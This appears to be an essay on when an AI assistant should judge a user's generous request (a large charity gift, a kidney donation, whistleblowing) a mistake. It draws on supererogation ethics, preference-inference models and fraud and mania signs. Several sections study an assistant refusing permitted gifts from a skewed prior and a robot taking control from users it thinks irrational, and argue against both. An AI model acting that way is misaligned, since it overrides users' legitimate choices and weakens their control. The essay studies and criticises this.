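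This resembles the dualism, but Parfit thinks the two kinds of reason can be compared, if only imprecisely. There may be no exact answer to whether ten months of security for one person outweighs the lives of five children she will never meet, just as there may be none to whether one of two very different novels is better. But when the choice is between a minute's discomfort and five lives, the reason to help is decisive. Unlike the dualism, the permissive view therefore lets us condemn the person who would not get his clothes muddy.

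Ethics has a parallel idea in supererogation. An act is supererogatory if it does more good than duty requires, usually through some sacrifice by the person who does it. A standard example is giving a kidney to a stranger, which is admirable but not required. The sacrifice is the natural explanation for why the better act isn't required, which can otherwise look paradoxical. Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), compares a rescuer who would ruin his shoes by saving a drowning child with one who would lose both legs, and only the second may refuse. Pummer counts damage to a person's projects and relationships as a sacrifice, along with lost welfare, and he allows that sacrifices she has already made may count too.

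Some philosophers therefore distinguish requiring reasons from permitting reasons. The distinction is central to Pummer's later book, *The Rules of Rescue*. In *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Sinclair doubts that it can support as much as Pummer wants unless he takes a stand on controversial questions in moral theory. Roughly, a permitting reason can make it acceptable not to do something without making it wrong to do it. If the pain and risk of surgery are permitting reasons, they entitle the man to keep his kidney but are not a moral objection to his giving it away. An assistant that treats the burden of a sacrifice as a reason to block it restricts the user with a consideration that should protect him.

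Some people don't accept that duty has a limit here, and others set the limit very low. According to a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, a minority regard every self-sacrifice as supererogatory, even when it would take little and benefit others greatly, which implies that even the man with the muddy shoes has done nothing wrong.

### Wolf on moral saints

Doing as much good as possible can also seem unattractive in itself. In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as it can be. Whether this person finds her happiness in other people's or gives up her own out of duty, if she spends all her time feeding the hungry, she has none left for novels, the oboe or tennis. Wolf finds such a life strangely barren, and is glad that neither she nor the people she loves most are moral saints. She concludes that moral value is only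 one of the things that make a life good, and that it is not always better to be morally better. If Wolf is right, the woman might have good reason not to make the gift even if Singer could prove that morality favours it.

Adams replied to Wolf in *Saints* (1984) that real saints such as Francis of Assisi and Gandhi were not bland and did not try to get the most moral value out of every hour. Vanessa Carbonell's *What Moral Saints Look Like* (2009) makes a similar case with Paul Farmer, an American doctor who spent much of his life treating poor patients in Haiti and was by most accounts excellent company. These examples show that extreme devotion need not make a person dull, but they don't quite refute Wolf. She was describing an ideal of maximal goodness, and Adams's saints escape her criticism partly because they fall short of it.

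Her argument is about a whole life, so it gives an assistant no reason to question a single gift of £20,000 or one kidney donation, because the woman could still play the oboe afterwards.

### The all or nothing problem

If the woman is free to keep her money, it may seem to follow that she is free to give it to any charity she likes. Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) uses a rescue to cast doubt on this. A building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both children by letting it crush your arms. Horton begins with two judgements that most people would accept:

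1. It is permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is such a large sacrifice.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost you no more.

Now suppose you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both. Doing nothing is permissible and saving only one is wrong, so it seems you ought to do nothing. That would leave a child to die so that you could avoid acting wrongly. In *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, McMahan (2018) describes a racist who would make a great sacrifice to save a white stranger but refuses to save a black stranger as well. McMahan cannot believe that morality would require the racist to save nobody, so that the white stranger would die because of his attitudes.

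Horton's solution is that your duty depends on what you are willing to sacrifice. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't use that loss as an excuse for not saving both. So you ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought at least to save one. Someone unwilling to save either child may still do nothing.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two problems for Horton's account. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's account it was her duty, which implies that no sacrifice is ever supererogatory. Second, the account treats hesitant people oddly. Suppose two bystanders both keep their arms, one of whom was willing to save the children but also willing not to, while the other never considered saving them. On Horton's account, only the first, more generous bystander has done wrong.

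Pummer accepts both of Horton's initial judgements but denies that they require someone who won't save both children to save neither. In his clearest case, one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also prevents a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either one drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may refuse to press anything, but it would be wrong to press the first button, since that lets a child lose a foot for no reason. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button that she must let a hundred children die. Pressing the first button is wrong because the second is better, but it is still far better than doing nothing. So a person who has ruled out the best option has a conditional permission to take the next best. In Horton's case, you ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both,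 you may save one.

I find this more convincing than Horton's solution because it lets an adviser criticize a sacrifice for doing too little good without implying that the person should have made no sacrifice at all.

### Whether to give and where

With Gift Aid, the woman faces a choice very like Horton's. If she qualifies, she can add the extra £5,000 at no cost to herself by ticking a box on the donation form. At £4,000 a life, that is enough to save another child. She has no duty to give, but if she gives and knowingly leaves the box blank, she lets a child die for no reason, unless she objects to the Treasury paying.

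Choosing between charities is more contentious. *Whether and Where to Give* cites a common comparison in which $40,000 could train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for two thousand people in Africa. Pummer assumes that nobody has to give the money, but argues that it can still be wrong to give it to the charity that does much less good.

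Pummer's main case involves two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop either train, but not both, by putting your arm on its track, which means losing the arm. You may keep your arm, but if you give it up, it seems wrong to save the one instead of the hundred. His principle is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from you. *Effective altruism for everyone* (Horton and Pummer, 2017) applies the same reasoning to charity in general, arguing that anyone who gives should give where the money does the most good.

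McMahan thinks that ordinary giving differs from the rescue cases. If the woman moved her gift from a dog shelter to a malaria charity, the dogs would lose out, whereas saving Horton's second child takes nothing from the first. She may also care about dogs, so that abandoning them is a further sacrifice. His explanation of the rescue cases also depends on timing. In an example of Shelly Kagan's that he discusses, someone enters a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird, but can carry out only one. She has already taken the risk, so saving the child requires no further sacrifice, and she must do it. If the child and the bird were near different entrances, she would have to choose before taking the risk, and McMahan concludes that she could permissibly go in for the bird. Donors also choose a charity before they give.

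The train case is a problem for the argument from timing because you choose a track before you lose your arm, yet saving the one still seems wrong. McMahan himself finds his conclusion about the two entrances counterintuitive.

His point about attachment is stronger, and Pummer accepts part of it. A donor may choose a charity that does slightly less good if it matters much more to her, but a slight preference is not enough. Suppose saving the hundred would give you a mild sore throat on top of the lost arm. Saving only the one would still be wrong. The woman who gives in memory of a friend therefore has a defence that someone who picked the first charity in a list of search results does not, although it weakens as the difference in how much good the charities do grows.

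This gives an adviser better grounds for asking where the woman is giving than for asking whether she should give at all. If she has no attachment to the charity, a better one gives her more of what she is paying for at no extra cost. But the personal sacrifices that excuse people from giving can also excuse them from giving to the best charity. Some supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping that do the most good, are strict about where people give and relaxed about how much. Berg (2024) finds several of the justifications for this difference flimsy and concludes that the movement probably is, or ought to be, more demanding than these supporters admit.

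*Is it obligatory to donate effectively?* (Caviola and Schubert, 2020) reports five preliminary studies in which participants generally did not think it wrong to donate ineffectively. They made exceptions when nobody else could help, or when the better option was better for some people and worse for none, as in Horton's rescue.

Criticizing a donor's choice of charity can also backfire, because she can avoid the criticism by keeping her money. Pummer replies that this would not make his view false, and that a few donors who switch to a much better charity could make up for many who stop giving. Whether they do depends on how much better the new charity is. Suppose ten donors each give enough to save one life, and criticism leads nine of them to give nothing and one to switch. The total falls from ten lives to five if the new charity saves five lives for the same money, but rises to a hundred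 if it saves a hundred.

The table applies each standard to the three requests, assuming that the facts are as the users believe.

| Standard | Giving £20,000 to a malaria charity | Giving a kidney to a stranger | Reporting falsified records and losing the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational egoism | A mistake, unless giving benefits her enough in return | A mistake, unless donating benefits him enough in return | A mistake, unless staying silent would be worse for him |
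| Present-aim standard | No mistake if it best serves what she now wants or values | No mistake if it best serves what he now wants or values | No mistake if he cares more about people's safety than about his job |
| Impartialism | No mistake to give this much, but perhaps one to keep the rest or to choose a less effective charity | No mistake if the recipient gains more than he loses, and keeping the kidney may be one | No mistake if the danger to others outweighs his loss, and silence would then be one |
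| Permissive view | She may give or keep the money, but should not choose a much worse charity without good reason | He may donate or refuse | He may report, and may stay silent only if the cost to him is large enough compared with the danger |

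## How an assistant infers whether a choice is a mistake

By the present-aim standard, the woman's £20,000 gift is a mistake only if it fails to serve what she now wants or values. An assistant can't observe her wants and values directly, so it has to infer them from her message, any earlier conversations, and what it has learned about people in general.

### Altruism weights and noisy choice

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often approach this problem with the same two-part model. The first part describes what a person wants:

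U = s + α × o

Here s is the change in her own welfare if she takes an option, o is the change in other people's welfare, and U is the option's total utility to her. The altruism weight, α, measures how much another person's welfare counts relative to her own. Someone with a weight of 0 is purely selfish, someone with a weight of 1 cares about a stranger's gain as much as her own, and someone with a negative weight wants other people to be worse off.

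Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses altruism weights in designing AI assistants. He calls the weight a "caring factor" and imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves a person's overall utility, including the part that comes from caring about others. Some economists think that people give only for the "warm glow" it brings them. Russell wants robots to allow for that possibility, but he assumes in his model that people do care about others. A robot built this way would count Alice's sacrifice for Bob as something she may want. If its designers fixed her weight at zero, it would apply rational egoism to her whether or not they meant it to.

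The design has an awkward result when a robot maximises the sum of two people's utilities. If Bob cares about Alice but she doesn't care about him, he will typically end up with less welfare than she does. Russell points out that Bob, as the model describes him, would resist any attempt to move resources back to him, though this seems less strange if Alice is his newborn daughter.

The second part of the model describes how wants turn into choices. People don't always pick the option they most want, so the model makes better options more likely without making them certain:

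P(option) = e^(β × U of that option) ÷ the sum of e^(β × U) over all the options

P is the probability that she chooses the option, e is a constant of about 2.718, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. Researchers call this noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann choice. (Some papers divide by the parameter instead of multiplying, so that a high value means more noise.)

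### What one gift reveals

Suppose that giving lowers the user's welfare by 10 units and raises others' by 30, while keeping the money changes nothing. The rationality parameter is 0.2. Every user has an altruism weight of either 0 or 0.5, and the assistant initially assigns a 10% probability to this user's weight being 0.5.

For a selfish user, giving has a utility of −10 + 0 × 30 = −10. Multiplying by 0.2 gives −2, so the probability that she gives is e^−2 ÷ (e^−2 + 1), or about 12%. For an altruistic user, the utility is −10 + 0.5 × 30 = 5. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 1, so the probability is e^1 ÷ (e^1 + 1), or about 73%.

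Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are altruists and the other 900 are selfish. About 73 of the altruists give, and about 107 of the selfish users give by mistake. So when the assistant sees a gift, the chance that it came from an altruist is 73 in 180, or about 41%. Each further gift from the same user multiplies the odds that the user is an altruist by about six, because an altruist is about six times as likely to give as a selfish user.

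| Gifts seen | Probability that her weight is 0.5 | Expected utility to her of giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | −8.5 |
| 1 | 41% | −3.9 |
| 2 | 81% | +2.1 |
| 3 | 96% | +4.4 |

An assistant can count each gift as separate evidence only if the user decided on each one independently. Three payments from one standing order reflect a single decision, so they count as one piece of evidence.

An assistant that acted on the last column would hold back the first gift and help with the second. This result depends heavily on both the prior and the rationality parameter. With a prior of 25%, the first gift would have been just worth making. With a rationality parameter of 0.5, a selfish user gives less than 1% of the time, and a single gift raises the probability of altruism from 10% to about 94%. People presumably make fewer random slips with half their savings than with pocket change, so 0.5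 is probably more realistic for the woman.

An assistant that assigns altruism a prior probability of zero cannot learn in this way. If it is certain that all 1,000 users are selfish, it expects about 119 of them to give and treats every gift as a mistake, even when one user gives a hundred times. Letting the assistant estimate the rationality parameter as well makes things worse. A selfish user never gives more than half the time, and she gets close to half only by choosing at random, so the assistant will conclude that a steady donor is choosing at random.

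An assistant could base its prior about a user's altruism on experiments. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants repeatedly chose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, with each payoff between 1 and 5. Most put a reliably positive weight on the stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. Taken literally, that is an altruism weight of about 0.11. In the example, giving is worthwhile only for someone whose weight is above a third, so an assistant that assumed every user was average would treat the gift as a mistake. But people who ask for help giving away half their savings are not a random sample, and choices over such small payoffs may be weak evidence about them.

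Stanley and colleagues compared 526 versions of the utility function. Leaving out altruism usually made the fit much worse. It also distorts the other estimates, because concern for the other person then looks like dislike of inequality. They warn that a single choice rarely reveals a single motive, since someone might pick a generous split out of kindness, guilt or indifference.

### Telling altruism from a warm glow

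Changing the circumstances can separate some of these motives. Suppose a second user doesn't care about the recipients but gets a warm glow worth 15 units from giving. The gift also has a utility of 5 for her, so she gives 73% of the time, just as the altruist does. If the gift does twice as much good, 60 units instead of 30, the altruist gives about 98% of the time, but the second user still gives 73% of the time because her glow doesn't depend on the results.

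*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves that, when people interact over time, an observer can't determine what each person wants for herself by watching only one group, even if the observer already knows everyone's altruism weight. The observer can determine this, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices, by watching the same people in several sufficiently different groups, even without knowing the weights.

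The proof relies on the strong assumptions that everyone knows what everyone else wants, that everyone's behaviour is close to the best response to the others, and that each person has one altruism weight whoever she is with. The woman who gives in memory of a friend doesn't fit the last assumption, and a chatbot rarely gets to watch its users in three groups. Russell also notes that it may be hard to distinguish someone who cares a lot about others but is envious from someone who cares a little and isn't.

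### Why behaviour is not enough

All these methods assume something about how rational people are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without such an assumption. They split a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases. The observer sees only the actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

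The proof takes one line, since a planner can simply ignore what the person wants and produce the behaviour anyway. The woman's giving would then have explanations such as these:

- She cares about children with malaria and plans sensibly.
- She cares only about herself, and has a bias that makes her give money away.
- She wants nothing at all and gives by reflex.
- She wants the children to die, and always does the opposite of what would serve her aims.

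More observation doesn't help, because one can adjust each explanation to predict the same behaviour in every situation. This is a deeper problem than the warm-glow case, where the two users eventually behaved differently.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. The reflex explanation is very simple by this measure because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. The malicious explanation is hardly longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of both the wants and the planner. The sensible explanation is probably long, since it has to specify how each bias works, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about the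 sensible explanation's length is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, though only an odd language would make the simplicity rule work.

One of their examples involves generosity. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds very strong cards, Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Knowing how Alice reached her decision would show which aim she had. In practice, we could also tell by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people like Alice think.

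People often agree about which of each other's choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and which nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he made at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. Russell says that the program should infer that he wanted to win and couldn't see far enough ahead. That inference is obviously right, but it is easy because everyone knows that a professional Go player is trying to win, whereas people don't share that kind of agreement about what a person is trying to do with £40,000.

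So the theorem doesn't make the assistant's task hopeless, but it does mean that no one can conclude from a gift alone that it is a mistake. That conclusion also requires an assumption about what people want or how they go wrong. One bad assumption of this kind is that altruism has a prior probability of zero.

### What the user says

An assistant can also use what the user says she wants, which is evidence the simplest models leave out. Suppose that 80% of altruistic donors, but only 10% of selfish ones, would say if asked that preventing these deaths matters more to them than the security they are giving up. (The figures are invented.) If the user says this, the odds that she is altruistic rather than selfish rise by a factor of eight, more than they would after a second gift. After one gift and one such statement, the probability that her weight is 0.5 is about 85%, and the gift is worth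 making.

The theorem also applies to what people say, since talking is behaviour too. A person who always did the opposite of what she wanted might also say she wanted the opposite. To use what she says, the assistant has to assume that people mostly know what they want and mostly tell the truth about it. Ordinary life depends on this assumption, and it seems to me much safer than any particular guess about what people care about.

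Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values are fallible and can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Russell notes that people can also be wrong about what they will like. His example is a woman who avoids durian, a pungent fruit, until someone slips a little into her fruit salad and she loves it. He thinks a tactful robot could be very helpful by alerting people to such possibilities. An assistant might similarly mention to a donor that she has never lived on ten months of savings and may find it more worrying than she expects, then leave the conclusion to her.

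### When to defer

An assistant that has done its best and still thinks the gift is probably a mistake has to choose between acting on its estimate and doing as the user asks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice in a model where a human repeatedly gives orders to a robot. The human knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to learn what she values from her orders, and it can disobey them.

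If a person never gives a wrong order, the best robot always obeys her. If she sometimes does, a robot that acts on its estimate of her values can do better for her than an obedient one, as long as its model of her is right. The worse she is at choosing, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

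In the example above, holding back the first gift spared users an average loss of 3.9 units per request. But if half of the assistant's users were altruists instead of a tenth, 86% of first requests would come from altruists, and each refusal would leave the user 2.9 units worse off on average. The assistant would be just as confident as before, and nothing in its reasoning would reveal that its prior was wrong.

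Milli and colleagues found that a robot given irrelevant extra considerations still did better than an obedient robot, but one missing considerations the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had obeyed. An assistant that leaves out altruism makes the second error. It would never willingly carry out the gift, because none of the values it considers would make giving the best choice.

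Milli and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The first is to estimate the person's values by asking only which values would make her order most likely, without any prior about what people are usually like. After one gift, this method picks a weight of 0.5, because the gift has a 73% chance under that weight and a 12% chance under the other, so the assistant helps. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this method obeys a person's first order whenever some possible set of values would make that order the best one, which gives her the benefit of the doubt. The second safeguard is to have the robot obey for a trial period while it tracks how often it would have disobeyed a first order. If that happens often, the most likely explanation is that its model of people leaves something out.

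The second safeguard suits a system with millions of users. If an assistant would question most of the large gifts it hears about, its developer should suspect that the assistant's judgment is wrong before suspecting that the donors are making a mistake.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short account of Russell's approach, makes a more general case for deference. A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has reason to let her correct it or switch it off, because it can learn about her wants from her intervention. That reason weakens once the machine is confident that it knows her values and that she chooses badly, since it then learns little from her objections. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot devoted to giving people what they want "would take control away from an irrational human". They add that their formal model cannot yet represent self-determination.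 A person may value making her own decisions even when somebody else would make them slightly better, and a model that leaves this out is an incomplete account of her values.

### "True" preferences in economics

Economists have had a similar argument. They traditionally judged a policy by how well it satisfied people's preferences, which they inferred from people's choices. Then experiments showed that choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. Suppose the woman would give £20,000 if the charity's form suggested that amount, but £5,000 if it suggested £5,000. Her choices alone don't show which amount she prefers.

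A common answer is that one of the choices is an error, and that economists should work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Critics call this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it depends on a strange picture of human beings, in which a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Purifying a choice means removing the shell's effects. But if no such agent exists, the question of what the woman would give without the form's influence may have no answer. Every form either suggests an amount or leaves a blank, and a blank also influences what she gives.

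The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned this criticism, and in their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers purifiers a way to avoid the criticism. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purifiers can then say that a person's preferences conflict and should be made consistent, without supposing that a rational agent inside her has already done this. The paper grants that this version still faces two pressing challenges. One difficulty is that consistency alone doesn't determine whether the donor should settle on £20,000 or £5,000.

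*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result about four principles. Two of them matter most for choosing between approaches. The first is that what is good for a person shouldn't vary with irrelevant features of the context. The second, consumer sovereignty, is roughly that her own choices should determine what is good for her. When her choices do vary with the context, an economist has to decide which principle to rely on. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, since in both cases the data don't settle the question and somebody has to supply a principle.

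The criticism is strongest when the only sign of a mistake is that the choice depends on its context or looks odd. It applies much less to the fraudulent website or the forgotten house deposit, because the assistant can mention either one without a theory of what the user's inner self would have done.

### What language models do instead

None of these models describes how ChatGPT or Claude works internally. A language model has no list of altruism weights for its users, and nobody has set its prior on generosity to 10%.

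The mathematics does appear in training. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the main methods for training on human feedback assume that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well. When people compare pairs of replies, developers commonly fit the scores with the formula for noisy choice, so that a better reply is more likely to win but not certain to. But those scores measure how much raters like a reply, not how much this user cares about children in Malawi. If raters assumed that generous users were confused, training could have the same effect as a very low prior.

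Researchers can add an explicit model on top of a language model. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave people short stories about everyday situations, such as two people sharing a burrito, and asked what they inferred about the pair. In their system, a language model lists what else the two could have done and scores each option for effort, risk and how well it satisfies their desires. A separate probabilistic model then infers what the pair want and how close they are. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the system captured the inferences people made.

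An assistant can easily misjudge why a user made a choice if it doesn't know what else he could have done. Sharing a burrito suggests intimacy if there was plenty of food, but much less so if the truck had only one left. Similarly, the employee's report of the falsified safety records is strong evidence that he cares about other people's safety if he could have stayed silent without risk, but weak evidence if inspectors were about to find the records anyway and would have blamed him. Chen and colleagues studied closeness, not altruism, but a similar system could in principle estimate an altruism weight and show how it reached that estimate.

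Other methods don't use numbers. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model record what a user does over several days, group the observations, and write down what seems to motivate the user. The model then repeats the process on its own conclusions. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave these conclusions 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for an earlier method. The conclusions scored lower for accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but Zhao and colleagues don't consider this a sacrifice. In a trial with 12 participants, an agent guided by these kinds of conclusions was better at addressing people's underlying needs.

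This is closer to what an assistant with a long memory might do with a donor, but its conclusion can depend on which behaviours it groups together. Zhao and colleagues give the example of juggling administrative tasks, which can suggest overcommitment when grouped with volunteering for extra work, and procrastination when grouped with unfinished priorities. Likewise, a £20,000 gift might look like conviction when grouped with a year of reading about malaria, and like a need for approval when grouped with a few messages about loneliness, even if the same woman did both. A critic can at least find the prior in a numerical model and dispute it. An explanation in words can be just as wrong while sounding perceptive, and the woman can correct it only if the assistant tells her what it has concluded.

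## Errors that can lie behind a generous request

If the charity were fraudulent, the woman's £20,000 gift would be a mistake by every standard discussed so far. Several other errors would also make a gift a mistake by all of these standards. It is hard to tell when someone is making such an error, since most generous people aren't.

### Fraud and invented emergencies

Fraudsters build fake appeal websites, send emails in the name of real charities, or invent charities. According to the Fundraising Regulator's *Give confidently to registered charities this Giving Tuesday* (2025), British police received 561 reports of charity fraud in the previous year, with losses of £2,160,169. These losses are small compared with what charities raise.

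Romance fraud costs far more. The fraudster starts a relationship online under a false identity, builds trust over a long period, and then claims to need money for a visa, a flight or medical treatment. The victim believes she is rescuing someone she loves, so her request for help with the payment is a costly altruistic one. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam, the highest of the eight scam types it covers, and the first payments are usually small. The American figures below come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

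| | Cases or complaints | Losses | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity fraud, UK (police figures published in 2025) | 561 | £2.2 million | about £3,900 |
| Charity fraud, US (2025) | 662 | $7.9 million | about $11,900 |
| Romance fraud, UK bank transfers (2025) | 6,335 | £39.2 million | about £6,200 |
| Romance fraud, US (2025) | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,100 |

These totals leave out victims who told nobody. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, counts only bank transfers that the victim authorised. Wrotham Parish Council's *Stay alert* (2026) reports more than £102 million lost to romance fraud in Britain in 2025, almost half of it by people aged 55 to 74. On any of these figures, an assistant has more reason to worry about a user sending £3,000 to a fiancé she has never met than about one giving to a well-known charity.

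Some signs of fraud can show up in a conversation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns of callers who press for an immediate donation, want cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency or a wire transfer, and won't explain how they will use the money. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Shares Charitable Donation Tips for Giving Tuesday* (2026) also warns of names that resemble those of real charities and of offers to send someone to collect the donation. In a romance scam, the strongest sign is probably a new emergency after each payment.

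Some of these signs are much stronger evidence of fraud than others. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 50 of every 10,000 donors who consult an assistant are dealing with a fraudster. Suppose 60% of these victims mention pressure to give today, as do 2% of the genuine donors, whose charity may be responding to an earthquake or have a matched-funding deadline. Then 30 victims and 199 genuine donors mention pressure, so only 13% of the people who mention it are victims. Now suppose 30% of the victims and 0.1% of the genuine donors have been asked to pay by gift card. That makes 15 victims and about 10 genuine donors, so about 60% of the people asked for gift cards are victims. An assistant therefore has good reason to check quickly when a donor mentions pressure, and to give a blunt warning when a donor has been asked for gift cards.

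A donor's confidence is weak evidence that they are not mistaken. In 2025, American investigators contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and the FBI reports that 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. Those victims thought they were investing, but someone sending money to a person they love is unlikely to notice a scam any sooner.

The woman can quickly check the charity by looking up its name and number on the official register, then typing in its web address herself instead of following a link. An assistant that can search the web can do this for her without asking about her motives. The check rules out the crudest fakes, but registration doesn't prove that a charity is honest. *Charities face rise in attacks from bad actors, Charity Commission warns* (Civil Society, 2026) reports 374 cases in 2025–26 of concern that someone was abusing charitable status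 for private gain. For a suspected romance scam, there is no register to check, and fraudsters increasingly use AI-generated images, so a better test is to tell a friend the whole story before sending more money.

If the user has already paid, she should call her bank at once. Under British rules in force since October 2024, victims have 13 months to claim back payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts. Banks returned or recovered 67% of romance scam losses in 2025. A user who is too embarrassed to report the fraud may not know she could get her money back.

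Warnings can also do harm if they put honest donors off. In *Charity donation fraud*, the British police service Report Fraud tells readers that most appeals are genuine and that the risk should not stop them from giving.

### Misjudging what a gift will achieve

A donor can choose an honest charity and still be badly wrong about how much good her money will do. Members of the public typically guess that the best charities helping the world's poorest people do about 1.5 times as much good per pound as the average one, while experts put the ratio at about 100. If the experts are right, a donor who picks an average charity loses about 99% of the good she could have done, rather than the third implied by the public's guess.

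The Happier Lives Institute (2025), which evaluates charities, found an even wider gap between the five best charities it knew of and a typical charity in a rich country such as Britain. It estimates that the best do about 1,000 times as much good, and that people underestimate the difference by a factor of more than 300. The ratio depends on contestable judgements, such as how to compare saving a life with relieving depression, but even a ratio of ten would matter to someone giving away half her savings.

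*The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) traces some poor choices to participants' misconceptions about disaster relief, charities' overhead costs, splitting a gift between several charities, and whether money does more good at home or abroad. A donor who compares charities only by their overheads, for example, can choose the one that does less good. Suppose the malaria charity spends 20% of its income on administration, and each £3,200 of the rest saves a life. The woman's £20,000 then buys £16,000 of nets and saves five children. If a rival spends only 5% on administration but its programme needs £19,000 to save a life, the same gift saves one child.

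An assistant can detect this kind of error fairly reliably when the donor gives her reason. If she says "I chose them because almost nothing goes on admin", she reveals a belief that the assistant can correct in two sentences. If she only names a charity, the assistant has no such evidence, since she may be giving in memory of a friend and already know that other charities do more. When people learn how large the differences between charities are, they give more to the most effective charity and less to an average one. This doesn't happen with every donor, and Caviola and colleagues found that donors lack motivation to give effectively as well as knowledge. A donor who hears the figures and keeps to her choice is probably no longer making an error about means.

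### Forgetting what the money is for

People also misjudge what they will need. Irregular expenses are easy to leave out of a budget, and a donor moved by an appeal for children may not think about repairs to her own home. If the woman kept £20,000 and spent £2,000 a month, she could cover six months between jobs and a £5,000 roof repair and still have £3,000. If she gave £35,000, the remaining £5,000 would cover only the roof repair.

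A user may be overlooking a coming expense if she mentions a fact about her near future, such as a lease that ends in June, a fixed-term contract or a baby on the way. Such facts are reliable evidence of the expense but weak evidence that she has forgotten it, since she may have a pension or a partner's salary that she had no reason to mention. A single question about what she has set aside will usually show whether she has planned for it. If she has overlooked something, she could give the money in instalments, or give part now and leave the rest to the charity in her will.

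Gift Aid can produce a smaller error of the same type. A charity claims £5,000 in Gift Aid on a £20,000 gift, and if the donor has paid less tax than that in the year, she owes the difference. On a £30,000 salary in England, she would pay about £3,490 in income tax and owe about £1,510. She could avoid this by giving half before the tax year ends in April and half after. An assistant that recommends Gift Aid without asking about her income could introduce this error into an otherwise sound plan.

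### Mania, dementia and scrupulosity

Some illnesses change how people give, but generosity alone is not evidence of illness, however large the gift. Most people who give away a great deal are well.

Mania is the clearest case. Under DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, a manic episode usually involves at least a week of unusually elevated or irritable mood and increased energy, along with several other symptoms. These can include grandiosity, racing thoughts, little need for sleep and reckless behaviour such as spending sprees. Giving money away can be part of the recklessness. The donor may feel certain that more money is coming, or that she personally will end malaria.

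A user might tell an assistant that she has slept three hours a night all week and feels wonderful, and raise her gift from £2,000 to £40,000 in two days. No single detail means much, because parents of newborns also sleep badly and people change their minds about amounts. The combination is more worrying, particularly if she usually writes very differently. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations can't notice that change, and even one with a long memory can't make a diagnosis from text.

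A person in a manic state is hard to persuade, but the episode will pass, usually sooner with treatment, so waiting corrects this error better than arguing does. A malaria charity will still want the money next month. Waiting delays a healthy donor's gift by a few weeks and may save an ill donor from ruin. Some people with bipolar disorder make arrangements while they are well, such as asking a relative to look over large payments. If a user has told her assistant about one, the assistant can remind her of her own instructions without judging whether she is ill.

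Frontotemporal dementia is harder to recognise because it often begins in a person's fifties or early sixties, before anyone expects dementia, and can leave memory largely intact at first. In the behavioural form, people lose inhibitions and judgement, and may hand money to strangers or respond to every appeal. But loss of sympathy is also a diagnostic sign, so many patients become less generous. The important clue is an unexplained change in character, alongside other changes such as tactless remarks, apathy or new compulsive habits. Relatives are far more likely than a chatbot to notice these.

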